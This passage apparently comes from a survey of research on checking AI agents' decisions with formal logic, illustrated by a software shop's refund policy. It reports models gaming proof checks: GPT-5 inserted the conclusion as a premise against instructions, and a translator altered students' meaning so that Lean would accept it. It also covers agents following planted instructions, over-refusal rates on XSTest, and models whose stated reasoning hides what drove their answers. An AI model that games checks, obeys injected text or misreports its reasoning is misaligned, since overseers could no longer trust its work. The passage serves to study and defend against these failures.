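In the *one-pass* runs, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. In some of these runs, Kim and colleagues put pressure on the model by telling it which answer to prove. They tried both "true" and "false" for every problem, and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. If the model proves both answers to a problem, either the problem is faulty or at least one translation is wrong.

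Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the one-pass outputs, but there was no sign of systematic gaming. Models that could not prove the assigned answer mostly reported failure. In the larger dataset, which had 203 problems, both attempts succeeded on at most four problems in any condition after Kim and colleagues removed the faulty ones. In the other dataset, both succeeded on 3 to 11 of 100 problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

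They also examined 124 wrong answers that came with valid proofs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so many of these 95 cases probably reflect a faulty problem or a mistake by the judge. The hint may have had some effect, since the judge found the translation unfaithful in 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint, compared with 12 of the 75 without it.

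In the *two-stage* runs, the model first wrote only the translation. A second call supplied that translation and the original text, with an instruction to add a proof without changing the premises or the conclusion. When the models gave a definite answer in these runs, it was right 70% to 91% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% in one-pass runs without pressure.

GPT-5 added premises against instructions in 107 of 909 two-stage runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases. In 59, the added premise was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof trivial. In 17, the premise was common knowledge missing from the text, in 13 it had no basis, and in 12 it created a contradiction. GPT-5 tended to add premises after its first attempts at a proof had failed.

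DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation at the second stage, but it made errors earlier. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the unstated rule that a win in the host city is a win at those Games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, found no proof and added the conclusion as a premise, although it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, so the premise and conclusion became the same formula. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

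Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's addition but not the error in DeepSeek-R1's version, which the judge also missed. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six errors it had overlooked, so the one-pass runs may contain some undetected gaming.

### Policies and newer models

Added premises threaten the shop less than these results suggest, because its checker would reject them. An error like DeepSeek-R1's is more dangerous because it would enter when a model first translates the manual, and every later proof would rely on it.

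The error rates don't carry over to policies. The models had to invent a new vocabulary for each logic problem, whereas the shop can define Opened and Defective once and have a person review a translation that it will use thousands of times. But real policies are longer and leave more unstated. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tests five language models on real contracts. Adding formal structure made their answers more accurate, but the models misread formal statements and added assumptions that weren't in the contracts. They also sometimes gave a plausible answer without running the solver on the formal version.

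Newer models translate much better, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each translation kept the meaning. It accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own single attempts. The two newer models also produced 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, and a closer review found real errors in only four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which weakens this result, but the review had agreed well with human experts on an earlier set of rejections.

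Error messages from Lean can help a model write code that Lean accepts, but that code may not mean what the text means. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of tools that included these messages. Lean then accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% also passed the test of meaning. The messages accounted for most of the gain in accepted code, and nearly half of that gain was code that failed the test.

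*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' written proofs, shows how this can happen. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was a small mistake by the student, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejected the literal translation, and the system then corrected the mistake so that Lean would accept the translation, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

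If a shop's returns manual sets a limit of 30 days on one page and 14 on another, a model that revises its translation until the contradiction disappears may choose one of the two limits itself. The encoded rules would then be consistent, but the manual would not, and nobody at the shop would know that they had to decide which limit to use.

### Translating there and back

*Roundtrip checking* looks for lost meaning without needing a correct formal version for comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do it in four steps, using a fixed vocabulary throughout:

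1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. A separate call, which does not see the original rule, translates the formula back into English.
3. A third call, which sees only the new English version, translates it into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

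The sentence "We do not refund opened software unless it is defective" might be translated as "if Opened and not Defective, then Barred" or as "Barred if and only if Opened and not Defective". A solver comparing them would return the case of a sealed box whose refund is barred, which the first formula allows and the second rules out. The shop then has to decide whether anything else can bar a refund.

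When a rule fails, a language model looks for the first step that lost some of the meaning. The system repeats that step with an explanation of the error, then redoes the later steps, for up to three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas statutes, 150 about traffic and 77 about wildlife, hunting and fishing. Depending on the model and the statute, 45% to 67% of the rules passed at first and 79% to about 85% passed after repairs. GPT-5.2 attributed most of its failures to the first step, mainly because it was instructed to examine that step first. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures instead, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed. The rules that still failed after every repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depend on another quantity, all of which are common in policies.

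A separate, small language model compared each original rule with the English version from step 2, to check whether rules that passed the solver's test were also translated more faithfully. A rule counted as *drifting* if the model rated the two versions as unrelated or contradictory. Rules that failed the solver's test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2's traffic rules, where 34.6% of failing rules drifted, compared with 13.7% of passing ones. About 16% of all passing rules drifted. These figures are rough because the small model can misjudge legal wording.

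One author also compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, three had minor errors and eight were faithful. Most failures in this small sample were therefore false alarms, which is acceptable if a person reviews them but wasteful if the system discards the rules.

A rule can also pass when both formulas are wrong. Suppose the manual allows refunds for opened software "if it is defective and the customer has the receipt":

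- First formula: if Opened and Defective, then not Barred.
- Back in English: "Opened software can be refunded if it is defective."
- Second formula: if Opened and Defective, then not Barred.

The solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent, but both omit the receipt. A shop manager who can't read either formula would probably still notice the omission by comparing the middle line with the manual.

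### Rules with more than one reading

Roundtrip checking works poorly for ambiguous rules because the English version in step 2 tends to spell out whichever reading the model chose in step 1. Hall and Eiers instead have a language model translate each requirement five times independently. A solver compares every pair of formulas and, if two differ, returns a concrete case where they give different results.

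The dialysis requirements, for instance, set the limit for detected air at 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. A language model then used the solver's cases to rewrite those 12, and afterward all five translations of every requirement agreed.

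That result is less reassuring than it seems because the rewriting can change what a requirement means. The rewritten air limits apply the lower limit to a flow of exactly 200, which is the cautious choice, but the original text left this open. Another requirement has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version mentions only the set rate, so the translations agree partly because the rewriting removed an option. Hall and Eiers show the new wording to the user, who may not notice such changes.

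The method also misses any ambiguity that the model always resolves the same way. If all five translations of "within 30 days" count from the date of the order, the solver finds no disagreement, even if the managers meant the date of delivery. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare three translations of each answer, have the same limitation.

### Choosing a translation that errs on the safe side

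Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, also start from several candidate translations, but they select among them without changing the text. A formula that guards payments only has to be *sufficient*, meaning that the text allows every refund that the formula allows. The formula doesn't have to mean exactly what the text means, so it may refuse some refunds that the text would allow.

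A solver first arranges the candidate formulas in an *entailment graph*, which links each formula to the weaker ones it entails. The search starts with the strictest candidates and moves from a formula u to a weaker formula v only if a language model accepts the extra cases that v allows, which are those where v ∧ ¬u is true.

Suppose u allows refunds within 30 days of the order and v allows them within 30 days of delivery. Nothing arrives before the customer orders it, so u entails v. But v also covers orders placed more than 30 days ago and delivered within the last 30 days. The language model has to judge whether the policy allows refunds for those orders. If it wrongly answers no, the shop turns away some customers who are entitled to a refund. An improper refund can get through only if the model wrongly answers yes.

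Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety properties for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent. An expert judged the choices for the other 20, after test deployments had established what each property allows:

| How the formula is chosen | Matches the expert's reading | Stricter but safe | Unsafe | No formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
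| A language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A language model judges each candidate as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row uses the same model as the first, so the improvement comes from asking narrower questions.

One property requires logging for all methods of a web interface. Four of the ten candidate formulas accept an interface with no methods, because "all methods" is then trivially satisfied. Three others also require at least one method. Amazon treats an empty interface as a violation, so choosing the largest group gives an unsafe formula. The graph search stops at the stricter one. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) also describes the largest group as less reliable when the candidates are more evenly split.

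Even with no failures in twenty cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. In a larger study of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may have been more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the extra cases and flagged the suspect choices, so a single misreading could have affected all three steps.

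An online shop may be willing to refuse a few valid refunds, but for a benefits office, refusing a payment that the law requires is also an error. Acar and Goldweber therefore also search for the strictest conditions that the text definitely imposes. The office could then approve claims that meet the sufficient formula, refuse those that violate one of these definite conditions, and send the rest to a caseworker. In the logging example, a person would need to decide only the case of the interface without methods.

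### From the verdict back to a sentence

After the solver decides, the customer still needs an answer in ordinary language. If a chatbot writes it, the solver's certificate covers the formula but not the chatbot's wording. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested five open models on reporting verdicts that a separate check had confirmed. Without interference, four of the models made no errors, and the fifth misreported 4 of 240 verdicts. An attacker can also make the wording contradict a correct verdict.

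Huang and Deng's remedy is to compute the conclusion from the verdict and print it directly, so the model cannot influence it. This also avoids a likely source of confusion in the refund example, where the verdict "unsatisfiable" means the refund is allowed. A short program can turn "unsatisfiable" into the fixed sentence "Our returns policy permits this refund", and "satisfiable" or "unknown" into "We could not confirm this refund". The chatbot can still write the rest of the message, but the shop should treat anything it adds about the policy as unchecked.

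## Whether the facts cited in a reason are true

The first line of the refund proof is "Defective (a fact in the order record)", and the proof is still valid if that entry is false. The shop can therefore pay a refund based on a false claim, even if the translation and the checker are both correct. Whether it does depends on who said the item was defective and on what evidence.

AI has made it easy to fake evidence of damaged goods. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes buyers who send AI-generated pictures of damage and ask for refunds without returning the goods. A court in Hengshan County, Hunan, convicted a man of fraud for doing this with durians and other expensive fruit. He faked pictures of rot and mould for more than 100 orders, worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit. An AI agent that accepted those pictures as showing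 rotten fruit could have attached a valid proof to every refund, even though the fruit was not rotten.

### Four kinds of premise

| Kind of premise | Refund example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a trusted record | The order date | Someone entered it wrongly, or it is out of date |
| Output of a sensor or classifier | An image model reports a cracked disc | The model makes a mistake, or the photo is fake |
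| Claim by the agent | "The customer asked for 40 euros" | The agent misread the message or made the claim up |
| Judgement | The customer reported the defect within "a reasonable time" | Careful people disagree, and no measurement settles the matter |

A customer's claim has no row of its own because it reaches the checker as a ticked box in the record, a photo for the image model, or the agent's summary of a conversation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that act on a user's unverified claim. The tool accepts any well-formed call, so the operator sees no error in the transcript.

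A trusted record can contain false claims. Palumbo and colleagues note that the rules in FORGE, their system for blocking agents' actions, rely only on the declared meaning of each fact, however the system obtained it. The shop should declare meanings that its evidence can support. It could replace Defective with two facts, ReportedDefective and TestedDefective. A ticked box is enough to establish ReportedDefective, but only a technician can establish TestedDefective. The managers have to decide which fact rule 3 requires. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar distinction for hotel bookings. If a hotel confirms a booking and later cancels it, it is still true that the hotel issued a confirmation, but no longer true that it is holding the room.

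The gate described in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own statements. One of its banking rules allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in data, 46.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none of 288 succeeded with the gate.

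In eight of those 288 runs, however, the agent followed the planted instruction and paid someone already in the transaction history, and the policy allows payments to such recipients. The gate also refused a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. The source of an account number is good but not conclusive evidence of whether the user wants to pay it.

### Checking the agent's claims against the server's records

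Ignoring everything the agent claims would waste useful information, such as what it expects an action to do. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, instead require the agent to fill in a form with each tool call, and a server checks the entries against its own records:

- It compares the stated purpose and effect with a certificate of what the user requested, and with the call itself.
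- It compares the stated tool with a registry and with the tools it has authorised for this request.
- It compares the cited policy rules with the current policy.
- It compares the untrusted sources that the agent says it depended on with a separate record of the agent's context.

If a claim contradicts one of these records, the server denies the call. If the evidence is incomplete or a record is unavailable, it sends the call to a person for review. It allows a call only if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk. The final decision is the strictest of those made by this check, the ordinary access controls and the controls on the action's effects, so a persuasive explanation can't win approval for a call that the other controls forbid.

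For amounts, the server requires

amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount requested.

Suppose a customer asked for 40 euros and the agent tries to refund 60. If the agent claims that the call refunds at most 40 euros, the claim contradicts the call. If it claims 60, the claim matches the call but exceeds the request. Comparing the claim with the request matters because the same model often writes both the call and the claim, and may make the same mistake in both.

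Some entries can only count against the agent. If it declares high uncertainty, the call goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty gains it nothing. The agent also can't lower the server's risk rating by understating the risk.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 68 tasks. In 48 *hard cases*, the agent's explanation contained a fault that should lead to denial, usually a contradiction with the server's records. Another 16 *soft cases* had problems that call for review, such as missing policy evidence, and 4 *aligned cases* had no fault. The main measure is the share of hard cases that the system wrongly forwards to the next step, where the server drafts the action. No action ran during the tests.

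| What the system requires | Hard cases forwarded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A free-form justification | 48 of 48 | 1.00 |
| A form with valid entries in all required fields | 44 of 48 | 0.92 |
| Claims that agree with the call | 28 of 48 | 0.58 |
| Claims that pass the full verifier | 0 of 48 | 0.00 |

All four versions forwarded every soft and aligned case. The structured format alone stopped only four hard cases, since an agent can fill in a form completely and still write something false. Comparing the claims with the call stopped 20, and stopping the remaining 28 required the server's other records.

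The perfect score mainly shows that the program does what its designers intended, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules that define the right answers. They also asked four language models to fill in the forms. Two models produced the expected outcome on all 24 first attempts, but another did so on only 7. Feedback on errors did not help overall, since 8 of 96 attempts went from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. None of the 64 forms for calls that the server should deny led to approval.

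A claim that repeats an error in the server's records still counts as a match. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified explanation may make human reviewers more confident when the underlying facts are wrong.

### Evidence that only looks right

More evidence helps only if someone checks where it came from and when it was collected. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies this problem in computer networks. Each agent controls one router, and the operator needs to know whether the whole network works after the agents change the routers' settings. A router may accept a new setting without the intended route reaching the other routers.

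The EvidenceNet system doesn't let the agents declare success. A trusted program runs fixed queries on the routers and records the source, command and full output of each in a dossier. It also keeps a counter that rises with every configuration change, and observations from before the latest change count as stale.

Zhang and colleagues prepared 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but which included evidence that was stale, substituted or from the wrong router. A method that judged only the contents accepted all 27, while the checks on source and freshness rejected them all. In 18 of these cases the network was working, so the conclusion was true, but the evidence did not establish it. The shop would have the same problem if it relied on a technician's report about a copy of the software that it had since replaced.

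They then tested whether language models could find defects that EvidenceNet's rules did not cover. They took six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each, for a total of 24. Each altered dossier had one visible defect:

- an outdated snapshot;
- output from a command that the dossier did not declare;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router.

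Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones each time. A fixed rule-based checker accepted all the clean dossiers and rejected all the altered ones.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that checker for these four types of defect, so its score doesn't measure how well it catches defects that nobody has anticipated. They recommend using rules to catch known defects instead of relying on a model's judgement. That seems right, though it doesn't settle who will find the unknown ones. A larger model than GPT-5.4 mini might do better, but the study found no benefit from adding a model as a verifier.

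A digital signature can show which router sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true, because a compromised router can sign a false one. Similarly, a valid signature doesn't make a customer's statement that the software is defective more likely to be true, unless signing it exposes the customer to some penalty.

### Premises that are only probably true

The refund proof treats Defective as simply true, even if it came from an image model that is often wrong. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion. Their system checks a chatbot's answers against a safety policy. For each fact the policy needs, such as whether the user's request is harmful, it asks a language model to answer "True" or "False" and reads the probabilities q_T and q_F that the model gives to those two words. The probability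 of the fact is then

p = q_T / (q_T + q_F).

For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "True" and 0.2 to "False", p is 0.75. ProbLog, a logic language that handles probabilities, then calculates the probability of each of the policy's conclusions.

In one example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model assigns a probability of 0.867 that the chatbot refused and 0.621 that the question is harmless despite its wording. The rule for excessive refusal requires both facts, so its probability is 0.867 × 0.621, or about 0.54. This is above the system's threshold of 0.5, so the system instructs the chatbot to answer.

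Suppose the reason for a refund depends on two premises: that the photo shows a defect, and that it shows the copy the shop sold. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With ten such premises, the probability that all of them hold falls to 35%. A long proof can therefore be valid at every step and still probably have a false premise.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct only if the premises are independent. If two premises are each 90% likely, the probability that both are true ranges from 80%, if they are never both false, to 90%, if they are always false together. Correlation therefore makes little difference in this case.

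Whether two checks make independent errors matters much more when the shop uses one to back up the other. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of fake photos. If their errors are independent, only 1% of fakes get past both, but if they miss the same fakes, 10% still do. The two models in the dossier study missed the same 24 defects, so requiring them to agree would not have caught any of those defects.

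The probabilities themselves may also be wrong. A model's scores are *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true. Chatterji and colleagues warn that their scores are not calibrated. In one test, a user asked about obtaining another person's official record. The model gave only 0.060 for a harmful request and 0.107 for a harmful answer, so ProbLog put the risk at 0.006 and the system let the answer stand. The arithmetic was correct, but the model had missed the privacy risk. (The benchmark's verdict is itself debatable here, because the answer directed the user to the proper government office.)

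They compared four methods on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. The same small model, Phi-3, wrote all the answers, and a different model scored them:

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 6.0% | 5.2% |
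| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through 11 fewer harmful answers than the language-model judge but refused 23 more safe requests. That is worthwhile if harmful answers are much worse than refusals, as Chatterji and colleagues argue. PL-Guard also lets a reviewer see which fact the model got wrong. A checker can confirm that the multiplication is correct, but it cannot confirm the value 0.867.

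An error rate measured on ordinary customers may also greatly underestimate how often fraudsters succeed, because they can keep trying. If an image model accepts 10% of fake photos and its errors are independent, someone who submits ten different fakes has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Agreeing whose judgement counts

The parties can also appoint an expert in advance whose answer will count, as in the contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues. For a question such as whether an image shows a defect, the expert may be a vision model or a human reviewer. The premise then changes from "the software is defective" to "the appointed reviewer found a defect in this photo", which the parties can establish from the record. Neither side can later reject the verdict on the grounds that another reviewer would have disagreed.

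This settles the dispute without making the verdict more accurate. If the reviewer accepts a fake picture of a mouldy durian, the refund complies with the contract, and the seller loses the fruit and the money. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest specifying what evidence the expert receives and when new evidence can reopen a question. Without such a limit, a fraudster who can't get a second verdict on the same photo can send another one.

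*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, limits the harm a mistaken judgement can cause. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Ordinary code restricts the agent to that file and to one email, addressed to Alice. A language model sees only the file and the email, and judges only whether the email faithfully summarises the file. Hidden instructions in the file could still fool the model, but its answer can only add restrictions, so the worst result is a bad email to Alice.

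For the shop, similar code could limit each order to one refund, within 30 days and for no more than the price paid. If a claim fooled the judge, the shop would then lose at most the price of the order. This limit wouldn't have stopped the man with the durians, who made a separate claim on each of more than 100 orders. The law professor Wu Shenkuo, whom 肖 interviewed, recommends that software handle small, ordinary claims and that staff handle frequent refunds, new accounts and large orders. The staff would compare the claim with the packing video, the original pictures of the goods and the shipping records.

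A software shop can also make lying less profitable by cancelling the licence key whenever it pays a refund, so that a customer who falsely reported a defect loses a working program. A fruit seller could ask for the durian back, but by the time it arrived nobody could tell when it had started to rot.

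## Whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision

A shop can encode its rules correctly and confirm every fact, but still not know whether its agent approved a refund because the product was defective or because the customer threatened to leave a bad review. The proof that the refund follows the rules is the same either way, so the shop has to find out what the agent does when the facts are different.

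### Changing one fact at a time

A stated reason is causally faithful if the facts it cites caused the decision. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on software that recognises emotions, tests explanations for sensitivity and invariance. For a refund decision, sensitivity means that changing a fact the reason cites should change the decision, and invariance means that changing a fact it leaves out should not.

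Agents built on language models don't always give the same answer twice, so testers have to compare rates. Let A(x) be the share of runs in which the agent proposes a refund for case x, and let x[f] be the same case with fact f changed. If the stated reason is causally faithful, then

- A(x) − A(x[f]) is large for each fact f that the reason cites;
- A(x) − A(x[g]) is close to zero for each fact g that it leaves out.

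Take the 17-day-old order for opened, defective software, from a customer who threatens a bad review. Two agents both propose the refund and cite the date and the defect:

| Change to the case | Agent that follows the policy | Agent that gives in to threats |
|---|---|---|
| None | Proposes the refund | Proposes the refund |
| The order is 45 days old | Doesn't propose it | Proposes it, and the checker blocks it |
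| The software works | Doesn't propose it | Proposes it, and the checker blocks it |
| The customer makes no threat | Proposes the refund | Doesn't propose it |

The shop has to look at what the agent proposes, not just what it pays. In the second and third rows, no money goes out in either column, so the payments alone would suggest that both agents respond to the date and the defect.

Changing one fact at a time can also mislead testers. Suppose a third agent proposes a refund if there is a threat or if the policy allows it. When both are true, removing the threat makes no difference because the policy still allows the refund, and changing the date makes none because the threat is still there. Testers would have to change both at once to see how this agent works. With 20 facts there are 190 pairs to try, and some agents may depend on combinations of three or more.

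Some facts should affect the decision even though the stated reason leaves them out. If the shop never refunds the same order twice, a note of an earlier refund should stop the agent from issuing another, although the ordinary four-line proof doesn't mention earlier refunds. Testers should therefore change only uncited facts that the rules treat as irrelevant, such as the threat.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation mentions a change to the input when, and only when, that change affects the model's judgement. In its example, a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the researchers then insert the word "secretly". The new explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes and leave it out if it doesn't.

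### Choosing first and finding the proof afterwards

An agent with access to a solver can easily produce a valid reason that had nothing to do with its choice:

1. The agent's language model reads the customer's email and settles on a refund because of the threat.
2. It asks the solver whether the rules and the order record entail Permitted.
3. The solver, which never sees the email, returns the four-line proof.
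4. The agent submits the refund with the proof, and the checker accepts it.

If the solver finds no proof, the agent can try its next preference, such as a partial refund or store credit, until one passes. The rules limit which actions the agent can take, but its preferences determine what it tries first. A better prover doesn't help with this, because it finds proofs for more of the permitted actions regardless of why the agent chose them.

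Language models can also misdescribe how they did their arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts two examples from earlier work on tracing computations inside Anthropic's models. In one, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead to 4. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

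A checker would reject the invented value in the first example but accept the explanation of 36 + 59, since carrying the one is a correct method and gives the right answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for written reasoning, separates these two failures by requiring both that the text consistently support its conclusion and that the reasoning influence the answer. Checking a reason against encoded rules tests its consistency but not whether it influenced the answer.

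### Two groups of a hundred customers

Suppose the shop's rules permit a refund for recent, defective software but don't require one. A hundred customers from each of two groups apply, and all 200 are equally eligible. The groups could be native and non-native speakers, or customers from two parts of a city.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Second group | 60 | 40 | 100 |

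All 150 approvals have valid proofs with the same four lines. The 50 refusals have no proofs because the agent needs permission to pay but not to refuse. An auditor who checks the approvals one by one will find nothing wrong.

The auditor also needs the number of refusals in each group, because approvals alone don't give the approval rate. The 60 approvals in the second group could have come from only 67 applications, in which case the agent would have approved about 90% of both groups. The refusals show that customers in the second group were four times as likely to be turned down. If the agent treated both groups alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in a million. With only ten customers in each group, nine approved in the first and six in the second, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about three times in ten.

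The auditor can still use the encoded rules to show that eligibility doesn't explain the gap, because a solver can confirm that Permitted follows for all 200 customers, including the 50 who were refused. If the agent had treated the second group like the first, about 30 more of its members would have got their money, but the auditor can't tell from the record which of the 40 refused members they are.

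Real gaps between the stated reason and the actual one are usually smaller. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. It compared two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that changed the decision but weren't cited as a ground for it in the model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 pairs of applications. In its reasoning on one pair with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version and as outweighed by good credit for the other. It cited religion as a ground in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

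Both accounts of the debt ratio could pass a check against lending rules that leave the weighing to the lender. A single decision also would not reveal the demographic effects that studies of hiring have found. Most of the hidden effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found were between 3 and 5 points, and they favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found advantages for female and Black candidates, and a penalty for disabled ones. It generated candidates with fully quantified qualifications, so it could separate the weight a model gives to qualifications from the weight it gives to demographics.

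### What language models write about their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they decided. Turpin and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of this. According to Barez and colleagues, the prompts in that experiment contained multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

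Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hints in exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. The study used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hints, such as a professor's suggestion or leaked information, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model had been trained predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

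In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked separately at the reasoning and at the final answer that a user would read. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, keywords about the hint appeared as follows:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
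| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but it appeared in the model's reasoning in 93% of cases. A shop that keeps the agent's reasoning would therefore have much more evidence of what influenced a decision than the customer who only gets the reply.

These percentages depend a lot on the counting method. A keyword search found a mention of the professor's suggestion in 97.6% of the cases that included one, but when a language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9%. A model can write "the professor suggests B" without indicating that this is why it chose B. Three ways of classifying nearly the same set of cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests with planted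 hints can overstate the problem.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore started from ordinary prompts, mostly real conversations with users. An investigating agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were the main cause.

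The models in these main tests did not write out their reasoning, so the results are about explanations of behaviour in general. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic has used to find hidden motivations. None helped to predict the effect of an edit. The tools' output usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A shop with such a tool might learn that its agent had registered both the threat and the refund, but not whether the threat led to the refund.

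Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found a similar gap between the concepts active inside a model and those that affect its answer. They recorded which internal concepts were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning, then removed the shared concepts and measured how much less likely the answer became. The amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for all cases. Some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

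How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also varies with how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, that step hadn't determined the result. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles.

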